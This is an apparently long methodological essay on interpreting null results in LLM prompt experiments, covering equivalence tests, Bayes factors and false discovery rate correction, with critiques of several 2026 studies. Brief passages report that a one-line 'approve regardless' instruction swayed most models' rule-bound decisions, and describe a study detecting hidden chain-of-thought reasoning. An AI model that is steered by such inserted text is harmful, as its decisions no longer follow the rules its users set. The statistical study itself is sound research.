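In *BT-APE*, Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026) tested a program that rewrites prompts automatically. A language model proposes a new version of the prompt, and the program scores it on labelled examples and returns to an earlier version if the changes stop helping. The task was to classify software requirements, for example as related to security or not. They used five models and three datasets, and measured performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error into a number from 0 to 1. Three of their comparisons gave null results, which differ a good deal in their value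 as evidence.

One concerned the choice of model. They used a Friedman test, which ranks the five models within each dataset and checks whether the rankings agree. It found no significant difference (p = 0.57), but there were only three datasets to rank the models on. In simulations, the test had a power of 7% for a small effect, 22% for a moderate one and 51% for a large one. The corresponding likelihood ratios are about 1.02, 1.2 and 1.9, so the null result is weak evidence even against a large effect. Zadenoori and colleagues call it inconclusive. (They also give a power of 16%, but that is for the effect they observed, and power calculated that way adds nothing to the p-value.)

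Their caution was justified. The scores used in this test don't match the scores for the same program in the paper's main results. For Ministral on the hardest dataset, for example, the test used 0.528, but the main results give 0.637. Running the same test on the main results gives a p-value of about 0.054 instead of 0.57, and an effect well above the size defined as large in the simulations. With so few datasets, that p-value is only a rough approximation.

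The null result about wording most closely resembles a rewording experiment. The program started from a prompt with either detailed category definitions taken from the literature or minimal descriptions. After rewriting, the detailed start scored higher in ten of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, lower in three and the same in two. Its average advantage was 0.015 (95% interval −0.012 to 0.041), which was not significant. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.15 and describes the test as one-sided, but a one-sided calculation from its rank sums gives about 0.07.

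This result does not show that domain knowledge in the starting prompt is unnecessary. The observed advantage of 0.015 lies halfway between no advantage and an advantage of 0.03, so the data support both about equally. Zadenoori and colleagues call domain knowledge "not necessary" when they present the result, but when they discuss the study's limits, they correctly say that the null results are not evidence of equivalence and that the test has limited ability to detect small effects.

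The results also differed between datasets, which the average doesn't show. On the hardest dataset, the detailed start improved four of the five models, two of them by 0.10. The fifth lost 0.08, and the average gain was 0.04. On the security dataset, no score changed by more than 0.002. The models already scored between 0.86 and 0.95 there, which may have left little room for the definitions to help. Five models on one dataset are too few to show either that the definitions help or that they don't matter.

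The remaining null result is much more informative. The program's scores differed from those of PE2, an earlier program of the same kind, by an average of 0.001, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.006. This comparison used the same 15 combinations, but the differences were small and consistent, so the interval excludes an average advantage for either program of more than about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger because the combinations share models and datasets, and the result is only weak evidence about other datasets. Still, it is reasonable evidence that the two programs perform about equally well on this task.

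### When "neutral" means "not significantly biased"

Researchers sometimes use a null result as a label and then base further results on that label. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose which of two groups of people to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They then repeated the questions with a cue favouring one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name, and again with the same cue favouring the other group.

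They called a condition "baseline-neutral" if, without any cue, the model's choices did not differ significantly from an even split between the two groups in a binomial test. Their main claim is that about 40% of these neutral conditions were still asymmetric, in that the cue moved the model more effectively towards one group than towards the other. They tested the difference between the two movements directly, rather than inferring it from one being significant and the other not.

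The life-saving questions produced plenty of data, which matters because the claim would be less interesting if the "neutral" conditions were really biased and had too little data to show it. The models answered every combination of group sizes from one to ten eight times, giving 800 answers per condition. If those answers were independent, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a model that chose one group 55% of the time, so a non-significant result would favour neutrality over that bias by nearly 5 to 1.

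The answers aren't independent, because the models usually chose to save the larger group. The group sizes fix most answers, so chance affects the total less than the binomial test assumes. This makes the test more informative for these questions. When Blandfort and colleagues reran the baseline, the share of answers choosing a given group moved by an average of 1.1 points. With 800 independent answers, it should have moved by about two.

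They also checked the results under other definitions of neutral. One requires only that the observed share be within 5 points of 50%. The strictest requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%, so a condition with too little data can't qualify. The table gives the number of neutral conditions under each definition and, in brackets, the share that were asymmetric. The second task, BBQ, is a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. The third, DailyDilemmas, has everyday moral choices, and its cues favoured values such as honesty or compassion instead of groups.

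| Task | No significant bias | Within 5 points of 50% | Whole interval within 45–55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 135 (44%) | 166 (46%) | 119 (44%) |
| BBQ | 28 (39%) | 51 (35%) | 19 (37%) |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 (9%) | 70 (10%) | Not reported |

The claim holds for the life-saving questions. Most of the conditions with no significant bias also meet the strictest definition, and the share of asymmetric conditions barely changes. BBQ gives a similar share, but only 19 of its conditions meet the strictest definition, so the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 59%.

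The "neutral" label is unreliable on DailyDilemmas, where at least 77 of the 147 conditions labeled neutral under the binomial test had observed rates 5 points or more from 50%. One likely reason is that some values appear in few dilemmas. Compassion, for example, appears in 26, and with 26 independent choices, an observed rate anywhere from 31% to 69% doesn't differ significantly from 50%. Asking each dilemma several times would narrow that range, but only for claims about those 26 dilemmas. Blandfort and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is poorly defined on this task, because the two options involve different values and there is no particular reason to expect an even split.

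The test also makes the opposite error when the sample is large. On the life-saving questions, at least 31 conditions were within 5 points of 50% but counted as biased, because 800 answers are enough to make a small departure significant. A label based on significance therefore depends partly on how many answers the experimenter collected.

The audit also tested ten rewordings of the "I personally would prefer" sentence on four models, using the choice between young and old people. Some versions were in capital letters or in the passive voice, for example. Blandfort and colleagues conclude that individual rates vary by a few percentage points while the direction of the asymmetry is stable. The direction is stable for most models, but some rates vary far more than that. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction held but the size of the effect changed considerably. When the sentence favoured the old,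 the model still chose the young 27% of the time with the original wording, 7.5% when the sentence was in lowercase and 0.1% when it was in the passive voice. Llama's rates on the life-saving questions moved by an average of only 0.6 points when the researchers ran the same prompts again, so noise is unlikely to explain differences this large.

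## How to show that an effect is negligible

With an ordinary significance test, a researcher who hopes for a null result can make one more likely by testing the model on fewer questions. Equivalence testing removes this advantage because its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some stated amount, and the researcher needs enough data to reject it.

The equivalence margin is the largest effect that would still count as negligible, and the researcher has to set it before seeing the data. No experiment can show that a net shift is exactly zero, but one with enough questions can show that it is smaller than, say, 5 percentage points in either direction.

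### Two one-sided tests

With a margin of 5 points, the experimenter tests two null hypotheses. The first is that the rewording shifts answers towards no by 5 points or more, and the second is that it shifts them towards yes by 5 points or more. If the experimenter rejects both, they can conclude that any shift is smaller than 5 points. Donald Schuirmann analysed this procedure in 1987 for checking that two drug products deliver the same average amount of a drug to the body, and Lakens wrote a primer on it for psychologists in 2017.

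If each test uses a 5% significance level and a normal approximation, both reject exactly when the interval

$$\text{observed net shift} \pm 1.645 \times \text{standard error}$$

lies wholly inside the margin. This is a 90% confidence interval. A 95% interval would be stricter than necessary, because the true shift can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once. At most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is 5%.

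For rewording F, with four changes in each direction, the standard error is √(0.20/40), or 7.1 points, so the 90% interval runs from about −12 to +12 points. Eight changes can't be split more evenly, yet the interval is still too wide to show that the effect is within a margin of 5 points, or even 10.

An effect can be both statistically significant and negligible. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked ten professional translators to score English-to-Korean translations out of 100, one passage at a time. The translators saw some passages alone, some in a document translated by a single system, and some in a document stitched together from several systems' translations. The equivalence margin was 3 points. Passages seen alone scored 1.09 points lower than those in stitched documents, with a 90% interval from −1.65 to −0.52. The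 interval excludes zero and lies inside the margin, so the difference is both significant and negligible. Passages in single-system documents scored 1.00 point lower than those in stitched ones (−2.05 to +0.04), a difference that is also negligible but not significant.

A small prompt experiment is usually inconclusive. The interval for F includes zero and extends past the margin on both sides, so the experimenter can conclude neither that F shifts answers nor that its effect is negligible.

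### How many questions equivalence takes

If the true net shift is zero, the number of questions needed for a margin *m* is

$$n = \frac{\psi\,\left(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2}\right)^2}{m^2},$$

where ψ is the flip rate. For tests at the 5% level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 1.28. The formula splits β in half because chance can push the interval over either end of the margin.

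| Flip rate | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 952 | 343 | 86 |
| 20% | 1,903 | 685 | 171 |
| 30% | 2,855 | 1,028 | 257 |

With a 20% flip rate, showing that a shift is smaller than 5 points takes about 685 questions, slightly more than the 626 needed to detect a shift of that size. With 40 questions, the smallest margin the experimenter could expect to meet 80% of the time is 21 points, too wide to be useful.

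These figures optimistically assume that the rewording has no net effect. If the true shift is 2 points, an experiment with 685 questions has only about a 54% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. The figures also assume independent questions, so repeated answers to the same question add less information than answers to new questions.

### When no answer changes

The zero-width interval for rewording H would pass any margin, so the experimenter needs an exact calculation. If the long-run flip rate is *r*, the chance that 40 independent questions show no flips is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰, and this falls to 5% when

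$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072.$$

The experimenter can therefore rule out flip rates above about 7% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The limit of 8.8% given earlier is higher because it comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail. Dividing three by the number of questions approximates the one-sided limit, and gives 7.5% here.

The same bound applies to the net shift, so H passes a margin of 10 points, while F fails it. H does not pass a margin of 5 points. That would take 59 questions with no flips, or 93 questions with one. Ruling out a flip rate of 1% would take 299 questions with no flips.

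### Choosing the margin

A good margin is based on a decision that the effect might change. Suppose the experimenter wants to report that a model answers yes to most questions of some kind, and it answers yes to 60% of them in the original wording. A shift of less than 10 points would leave that statement true, so the margin can be just under 10. If the report ranks two models whose rates differ by 4 points, a 10-point margin is too wide, because a shift of just over 4 points in one model's rate could reverse the ranking.

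Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, chose their equivalence margin less convincingly. They compared models instead of prompts, but the same reasoning applies. Forty-seven volunteers rated ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert reference answers, and the ratings became a deviation score from 0% (completely faithful) to 100%. Two models scored 47% and 49%, and the other eight fell between 77.6% and 80.5%. The differences among the eight were not significant, but they rightly saw that this wasn't enough to call the models equivalent, so they ran equivalence tests on all 28 pairs.

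All 28 passed at the main margin of 5 points, and 24 passed at 3 points. The planned check at 7 points adds no information, because an interval within 5 points is always within 7.

They justify the 5-point margin by comparing it with the gap between the two groups of models, which they say is 30 to 48 points across subject areas. This argument is weak. A difference isn't harmless just because another is much bigger, and the gap to the other two models doesn't help someone choosing among the eight similar ones. The gap also comes from the same data as the tests, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the margin as fixed in advance. In their own results, the gap for professional knowledge is only 19 points, below the range they give.

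The test they describe also doesn't fit their results well. It is an unpaired test on the 62 questions, and with the confidence intervals they report, it couldn't have passed any pair at 3 points, not even DeepSeek and Qwen, which had the same average. A paired test would explain the results much better. The eight models' scores have an average correlation of 0.90 across questions, and with the spread implied by their analysis of variance, a paired test would pass all 28 pairs at 5 points and about 24 at 3. The conclusion that the eight models are close probably stands, but they probably reached it with a different test from the one they describe.

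The 3-point margin in the translation study is also debatable. When the translators scored passages on their own, the top seven of the ten sources (nine systems and a human translator) were within 3.3 points of each other, so a change of almost 3 points could reorder most of the ranking. Kim and colleagues tested rankings separately. They had required the lower confidence limit for the agreement between coherent and stitched rankings to reach 0.667. It was 0.54, so by their own criterion they showed that the scores were equivalent but did not show that the rankings were.

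### Whether the answers could have moved

A narrow interval around zero can also occur because the probability of an answer is close to 0% or 100%, where a given change in log-odds changes it much less than it would near 50%. A rise of one unit in the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 0.1% chance to only 0.27%. A rewording can therefore pass a strict equivalence test even when it substantially influences the model.

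To check for this, the researcher can add a positive control, a change that ought to matter, and see whether the same set-up detects it. The experimenter with 40 questions could negate each one, turning "Is there a tumor?" into "Is there no tumor?", which should reverse the answers. If most answers stay the same, the null results for rewordings E to H are very weak evidence about the effect of wording.

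A strong control like this shows only that the experiment can detect large effects. To imitate a 10-point shift, the experimenter could negate just four of the questions that got a yes. Even if the model reverses all four answers, the exact test gives p = 0.125, so the experiment fails to detect an effect known to exist.

Kim and colleagues used their control to rule out a different explanation for the equal scores, that translators couldn't tell stitched documents from coherent ones. Three other raters looked at 102 pairs of passages, one coherent and one stitched in each pair, and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They picked the coherent passage 87% of the time. Since the inconsistency was noticeable, the equal scores suggest that the scoring method doesn't measure it. The scores did vary across systems, with averages from 78 to 90 for passages seen alone.

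### Bayes factors for no effect

The Bayes factors given earlier compared no shift with a shift of 10 points in either direction. The vaguer alternative of "some net shift" makes no definite predictions until the researcher specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible sizes of shift.

F's eight changed answers split four to four. If changes are equally likely to go either way, this split has a probability of 27%. An alternative that treats every long-run split as equally plausible, from all changes going to no to all going to yes, gives each of the nine possible outcomes a probability of 11%, so the Bayes factor is 2.5 to 1 for no shift. If the alternative instead puts most of its weight on long-run splits between 30% and 70%, the observed split has a probability of 23% and the Bayes factor drops to 1.2. It drops because the second alternative gives more weight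 to small shifts, which are harder to distinguish from no shift.

With a lot of data the dependence is simple. The Savage-Dickey method calculates the Bayes factor for a null hypothesis as

$$BF_{01} = \frac{\text{density at zero after seeing the data}}{\text{density at zero before seeing the data}}.$$

The Bayes factor for no effect is the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero. When the data are precise, the prior barely affects the posterior density. But spreading the prior over twice the range halves the prior density at zero, which doubles the Bayes factor. A researcher can therefore make the Bayes factor as large as they like by spreading the prior over a wide enough range of effects.

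### Emotional appeals and rule-bound decisions

Chun and Elkins (2026) make an unusually thorough case for a null effect in *The Paradox of Robustness*. They asked eight models to decide nine invented cases: three grade appeals, three loan applications and three emergency patients. Each case had explicit rules. In one, the applicant's credit score was 672 and the minimum was 680, so the correct decision was to refuse the loan. Each prompt also included an instruction to ignore inadmissible information, and either an emotional appeal or a neutral passage of about the same length. The appeals came in three strengths and two writing styles. Chun and Elkins collected 16,564 valid answers, 14,618 of them for this comparison.

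The emotional appeals lowered the rate of favourable decisions by 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). The whole interval lies well within the paper's 3-point margin for a negligible effect. The paper concludes that this is "not merely absence of evidence but evidence of absence".

For these nine cases, the evidence is even stronger than that interval suggests. The interval is as wide as it would be for 14,618 unrelated answers, so it includes the difference between cases that deserve approval and cases that don't as noise. Comparing answers within Chun and Elkins's matched pairs removes that noise. Of 6,734 pairs, 88 changed towards approval and 106 towards refusal, a net shift of −0.3 points with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to +0.1. Their regression, which allows for differences between models and cases, gives the same interval.

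A claim about other cases has to count each case as one observation, which leaves a sample of nine. The average shift was between 0 and +0.4 points in seven cases, −1.6 in one and −3.1 in another. The mean of these nine averages is −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to +0.5. The interval is rough because there are so few cases, but it too falls inside the margin.

Their reasons for choosing a 3-point margin are mixed. They cite differences of 4–5% in approval rates as the threshold for unfair lending, disagreement of about 5% between staff who assess emergency patients, and bands of 2–3% used in rounding grades. Only the lending figure concerns a systematic difference in decisions. Disagreement between staff is more like a flip rate, and a rounding band is a number of marks. The choice of margin hardly matters for the main result, which would also pass at 2 points, but it matters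 for some of the other results.

### Clear-cut cases and the positive control

The main weakness is that the cases were easy. The four leading commercial models agreed on 99.7% of decisions, so most answers were probably close to a floor or a ceiling. In three of the nine cases, the correct decision was already favourable, so an appeal had almost no room to help. The result shows that emotional appeals rarely overturn an obvious decision, not that they have no influence.

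Chun and Elkins reply that most real institutional decisions are clear-cut, and that people are swayed even when the right answer is clear. One of their examples is an experiment in which describing the same two disease programmes in terms of lives saved or lives lost changed people's choices by about 50 percentage points. But both programmes saved the same number of people on average, so neither was the right answer, and the choice resembles a borderline case more than a credit score below the minimum. Their better example is a review of 48 studies in which jurors were still influenced by evidence they had been told to disregard.

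They also tried three borderline cases. The models approved one every time, so it was not borderline for them. In the medical case, the shift was −0.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to +10.6. In the third, a student had finished 40% of an assignment and the rules asked for "substantial progress". The emotional appeal raised approvals by 8.2 points overall (−1.5 to +17.9), with increases of 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. These biggest shifts appeared where approval rates had room to rise or fall, but each model gave at most 20 answers per version and these are the largest of many comparisons, so Chun and Elkins reasonably treat them as a lead to follow up.

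As a positive control, Chun and Elkins changed a fact so that the correct decision reversed, for example by raising the credit score from 672 to 700. The models gave the new correct decision 82.2% of the time. The rate was 97–100% in four of the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% in two of the grade appeals. In the case with the 44% rate, the student had missed a deadline without documentation. Because the models usually failed to reverse their decision in that case even when the facts called for it, their lack of response to emotional appeals there is poor evidence that they resist them. Chun and Elkins attribute the failures to difficulty in interpreting the rules on documents, not to general rigidity. The good results elsewhere support this explanation, but the academic cases still lack a reliable control.

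A second control, a one-line instruction to approve regardless, worked better. It raised approvals from 34% to 85%, and seven of the eight models largely complied, so text alone could change most models' decisions. No human raters judged the appeals, so whether they were moving remains untested. Chun and Elkins did try stronger appeals written by another model, and the shift was +0.6 points, but the interval ran from −3.6 to +4.8.

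To test another objection, that the models simply obeyed the instruction to ignore the appeals, Chun and Elkins removed that instruction and found a shift of +1.0 points (−2.5 to +4.6). They also removed the rules that made personal stories inadmissible and put the appeal among the facts of the case, which gave +2.4 (−1.1 to +5.8). These estimates are small, but the intervals allow shifts of 4 or 5 points towards approval. Chun and Elkins describe the last result as within the margin, but its interval extends beyond the margin.

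### A prior taken from human studies

Chun and Elkins rely mainly on a Bayes factor of 18.7 in favour of no effect. They measured effects as Cohen's *h*, a difference between two proportions on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Their prior has a scale of 0.3, taken from human studies that found effects of 0.3 to 0.8. At the approval rate in their data, about 35%, this prior gives a 50% chance that an emotional appeal raises approvals by more than 10 points. The Bayes factor therefore shows that emotional appeals do not affect the models the way they affect people, but it is much weaker evidence against an effect of 2 or 3 points.

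They checked other scales for the prior:

| Prior scale (*h*) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 31.2 |
| 1.0 | 62.5 |

They take this as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but with this much data the Bayes factor has to rise in proportion to the prior's scale. Under every prior in the table, effects are expected to be larger than the margin. A prior with a scale of 3 points, about 0.06 in *h*, would give a Bayes factor of only about 4. They also report a value of 120 from a standard approximation, but when the estimated effect is close to zero, that approximation gives roughly the square root of the sample size, which is 121 for a sample of 14,618.

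The claim that models are 100 times less susceptible than people has a similar weakness. It divides a typical human effect by an estimate close to zero, so small changes in the estimate change the ratio greatly. If the true effect were 1.7 points, at the far end of Chun and Elkins's interval, the models would be only about eight times less susceptible. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that they did not have people decide the same cases, and call such a study the most important next step. A large gap between models and people is still likely.

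### Averages and single models

An average effect across eight models can be negligible even when the effect on one of them isn't. An interval that merely overlaps the margin doesn't show that an effect is negligible, since even an interval from −40 to +1 overlaps a 3-point margin. Chun and Elkins nevertheless conclude that the effects are practically zero because all eight intervals fall within or overlap the margin.

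Most of the models pass anyway. Six of the 95% intervals lie clearly inside the margin, and DeepSeek's reaches +3.0, so its 90% interval would fit. Mistral-7B fails, with a shift of −2.6 points and an interval from −4.5 to −0.5. Chun and Elkins caution that 63 more of its answers were missing for the neutral passages than for the emotional ones, which could account for the shift. The missing answers are a good reason to doubt the effect, but they don't show that it is negligible.

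The intervals for all four groups of models, sorted by how developers trained them, extend beyond the margin, as do those in nine of the twelve experiments in the summary. This is partly because these intervals, like the one for the main result, seem to include variation between cases. In a test with unusual thresholds, every model had exactly the same approval rate with and without the emotional appeal in every case, yet the reported interval runs from −7.3 to +7.7. The published intervals don't show equivalence in these experiments, but a paired analysis might do so in many of them.

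An average across models can hide a larger effect on one of them. In an extension to five immigration cases, emotional appeals raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points (+0.4 to +1.1) across 14,183 answers, which is statistically significant but well inside the margin. For Llama-3-8B alone, the increase was 6.1 points (+3.2 to +8.7). That interval lies entirely outside the margin, so by Chun and Elkins's standard the effect on this model was not negligible.

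## Benjamini-Hochberg correction in a small family of tests

If none of the eight rewordings in the invented experiment had any effect, and the tests were independent with a false-alarm rate of 5% each, at least one test would be significant 34% of the time. The exact McNemar test has a false-alarm rate of only 1.9% when 20% of answers change, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to 14%.

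A family of tests is a set whose errors the researcher controls together. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive in the family. For the eight tests here, it lowers the significance level to 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than necessary, because a study's overall conclusion may still hold if one of twenty reported effects is false. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when no results are significant.

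### How the procedure works

The researcher ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a limit *q* for the false discovery rate, and finds the largest rank *i* for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q.$$

The test at that rank and all tests with smaller p-values are significant. The table shows this procedure applied to the eight rewordings with *q* = 0.05.

| Rank | Rewording | p | Threshold | Adjusted p (Benjamini-Hochberg) | Adjusted p (Holm) |
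|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.0039 | 0.00625 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 2 | B | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0.11 |
| 3 | C | 0.031 | 0.01875 | 0.078 | 0.19 |
| 4 | D | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.20 |
| 5 | E | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 6 | G | 0.625 | 0.0375 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | F, H | 1 | 0.04375, 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

Four rewordings were significant before the correction, but only A is afterwards. A result's adjusted p-value is the smallest *q* at which it would be significant. To calculate adjusted p-values, the researcher multiplies each p-value by *m*/*i*, then lowers each product to match any smaller one further down the list. C's product of 0.083 is lowered to D's 0.078, because C must be significant whenever D is.

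Like Bonferroni, Holm's method (last column) controls the chance of any false positive, but it is slightly more powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All three corrections leave only A significant.

The limit *q* can be higher than 0.05. At *q* = 0.10, rewordings A to E would all be significant, including E, which wasn't significant even without a correction. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, note that researchers who screen many candidates for further study may well choose a higher *q* than the usual significance level. This is reasonable for an experimenter looking for wordings to retest, but only if they choose *q* before seeing that 0.10 gives five significant results and 0.05 gives one.

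### Why it controls the false discovery rate

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof for independent tests. If the p-value of a rewording with no real effect were replaced with zero, the procedure would produce some number of significant results, *r*, which depends only on the other seven p-values. The rewording is significant exactly when its actual p-value is at most *rq*/*m*, and the total number of significant results is then also *r*.

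Because the rewording has no effect, its p-value is that small with a probability of at most *rq*/*m*. When it is, this false positive makes up 1/*r* of the significant results. The expected contribution to the false discovery rate is therefore at most

$$\frac{rq}{m} \times \frac{1}{r} = \frac{q}{m}.$$

The thresholds rise in equal steps so that the *r* cancels. More discoveries loosen the threshold, but each false one is a smaller fraction of the total. If *m*₀ of the rewordings have no effect, their contributions to the false discovery rate add up to at most *m*₀*q*/*m*, which can't exceed *q*.

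If no rewording has an effect, every significant result is a false positive. The share of false positives among significant results is then 100% when there are any significant results and zero when there are none, so its average is the probability of at least one false positive. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% is therefore the same as controlling the chance of any false positive at 5%. When some effects are real, the two differ, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure no longer guarantees a 5% limit on the chance of any false positive.

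The limit applies to an average over many experiments, including those with no significant results, so it doesn't mean that A has a 5% chance of being a false positive. Suppose one rewording has the 10-point effect from the power calculation and the other seven have no net effect, each changing 10% of answers in each direction. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is under 1%, but only because most such experiments have no significant results. In the rest, about a fifth of the significant results are false positives.

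### Correction makes null results easier to get

The false discovery rate does not measure how often the procedure misses effects. A researcher who never declared anything significant would have a false discovery rate of zero. Rewordings B, C and D lose their significance after the correction, but this does not show that their effects are small or absent, and their net shifts are still 17.5, 15 and 17.5 points.

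Statisticians designed these corrections to restrain researchers who want to find effects. But a researcher who hopes to show that wording doesn't matter benefits from a stricter threshold, and can make it stricter by adding more rewordings to the family. A null result after correction is weaker evidence of robustness than one without correction, even though it sounds more rigorous. At the Bonferroni threshold, a null result on 40 questions favours no shift over a 10-point shift by only 1.03 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 without correction.

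*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correction can remove an inconvenient result. The researchers tested whether models reason step by step when nobody asks them to. They compared a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt with its behaviour when asked for step-by-step reasoning and when asked for only the answer. A positive score means that the neutral behaviour is closer to step-by-step reasoning. They tested two models on four tasks of 50 questions each, using two software and hardware set-ups, which gave 16 scores. Two of the tasks, single-step arithmetic and simple factual questions, were negative controls. They need no multi-step reasoning, so their scores should be near zero.

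Seven of the 16 scores were significant before correction, and six remained significant after either Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The score that lost significance was a negative control: one model's +0.58 on arithmetic, whose p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.105 under Benjamini-Hochberg. Singh and colleagues point this out and warn that "non-significance after correction is not an equivalence result".

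The warning is justified, since the correction changes neither the score nor its uncertainty. A 95% interval calculated from the uncorrected p-value runs from about 0.01 to 1.15, and the same model scored only 1.41 on the school mathematics problems that supply the main result. All eight control scores were positive, averaging 0.28. These results aren't independent, because both models and both set-ups used the same questions, but the pattern suggests a small positive bias that eight separately corrected tests are poorly suited to detecting.

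### Dropping or adding a test

Whether B is significant depends on which other rewordings are in the family, even though its own 40 pairs of answers stay the same.

| Family | Tests | Significant rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| All eight rewordings | 8 | A |
| Without one of F, G and H | 7 | A |
| Without two of them | 6 | A, B |
| Without all three | 5 | A, B, C, D |
| All eight plus a successful positive control | 9 | A, B |

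In the family of five, C's p-value of 0.031 is above its threshold of 0.03, but C is still significant because D's p-value of 0.039 is below the next threshold of 0.04. Removing three rewordings that had almost no effect increased the number of significant results from one to four.

Removing tests after seeing the results breaks the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's guarantee, which assumes that the hypotheses are fixed in advance. Suppose none of the eight rewordings has an effect, the tests are independent, and the p-values can take any value between 0 and 1. Dropping the three largest p-values and correcting for the remaining five then raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

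A successful positive control, such as negating every question, has a similar effect. Its tiny p-value ranks first, so A and B are compared with higher thresholds. The false discovery rate for the family of nine is still below 5%, but the control counts as a true discovery and lowers the expected proportion of false ones, even though its result was never in doubt. If none of the eight rewordings has an effect, the chance of at least one false positive among them is almost 9%. A positive control is worth running, but it shouldn't be in the same family as the rewordings.

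### What belongs in the family

Fixing the family beforehand prevents such choices from depending on the results, but the experimenter still has to decide which tests to include. Some argue for including every test in the study, since each is another chance of a false positive. Other statisticians recommend no correction at all, because each comparison is about a separate question. On that view, the evidence about changing formal language to casual language can't depend on whether the experimenter also tried capital letters.

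The dispute has affected public policy. In 1979, Needleman and colleagues reported that children with moderately raised lead levels did worse on several psychological measures, and their results contributed to a US review of lead standards. They corrected separately within three families of tests: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and tests of verbal processing and reaction time. Critics argued that they should have corrected for all 35 measures together. Benjamini and Yekutieli analysed the results both ways. With Hochberg's method, another way to control the chance of any false positive, six results were significant in separate families but only two in a joint one. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, nine were significant either way.

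The procedure was stable here because many of the 35 results had small p-values. Merging families added tests, but it also added discoveries, which raised the thresholds. Benjamini and Yekutieli mention that controlling the false discovery rate within each family also controls it overall if the families are large and each contains some real effects. A family of eight rewordings may meet neither condition.

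A middle position is to group tests by the claim they support. Singh and colleagues put the 16 scores behind their main claims in one family and 24 robustness checks, which repeated a result after leaving out one part of the score, in another. This is the best of the three rules for prompt experiments because it ties the correction to what the researcher will conclude. If the experimenter plans to publish a list of wordings that change the answers, all eight rewordings belong in one family. If the experiment was about rewording D and the others were included out of interest, D can be its own family. The weakness is that a researcher can always find a narrower claim after seeing the results, so the claims also need to be written down first.

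Reports don't always make clear which tests belong to the family. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) briefly state beside a corrected p-value that the correction covers seven datasets and two performance measures.

### Sixty tests of prompt edits

Gong and Wen (2026) ran a larger family of tests in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They studied programs that improve a prompt by repeatedly editing it and checking the accuracy of the answers. Their main data were 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts, with the change in accuracy from one to the next. Another model had scored each prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and politeness. They ran one test for each feature on each of five types of task, 60 in total, to see whether edits that increased the feature tended to raise or lower accuracy.

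Eleven results were significant without correction. About three would be expected by chance if none of the features mattered, so some of the 11 are probably real, but the uncorrected results don't show which. Two results, both on sequential tasks, remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Adding redundant or irrelevant information was associated with lower accuracy, and adding prompts to monitor one's own reasoning was associated with higher accuracy. Gong and Wen call these two results confirmatory and the other nine exploratory. Treating results that lose significance as exploratory is sensible because it keeps them as leads without calling them effects or null results.

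A separate family of 15 tests concerned phrases that the programs had inserted, and two of those results also survived. Because the threshold depends on the size of the family, the second-smallest p-value had to be at most 0.0017 in the family of 60 and at most 0.0067 in the family of 15. The paper marks significance with stars instead of giving the p-values, so readers can't check whether all four results would survive in a single family of 75.

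The correction also can't fix p-values that are too small to begin with. Of the 60 tests, the two that remain significant after correction both come from one dataset, in which models join the last letters of words. Gong and Wen estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole combinations of dataset and model, which is appropriate if results within a combination are related. But one dataset and five models give at most five combinations to resample, far too few for a reliable p-value near 0.001.

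### The cost in power

Suppose one of the eight rewordings has the 10-point effect and the other seven have large p-values. The p-value for the real effect then has to meet the first threshold, 0.00625, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is no more powerful than Bonferroni. Significance takes six changes, all in the same direction, without correction and nine with it, because eight give a p-value of 0.0078. With 40 questions, the power falls from 17% to about 3%.

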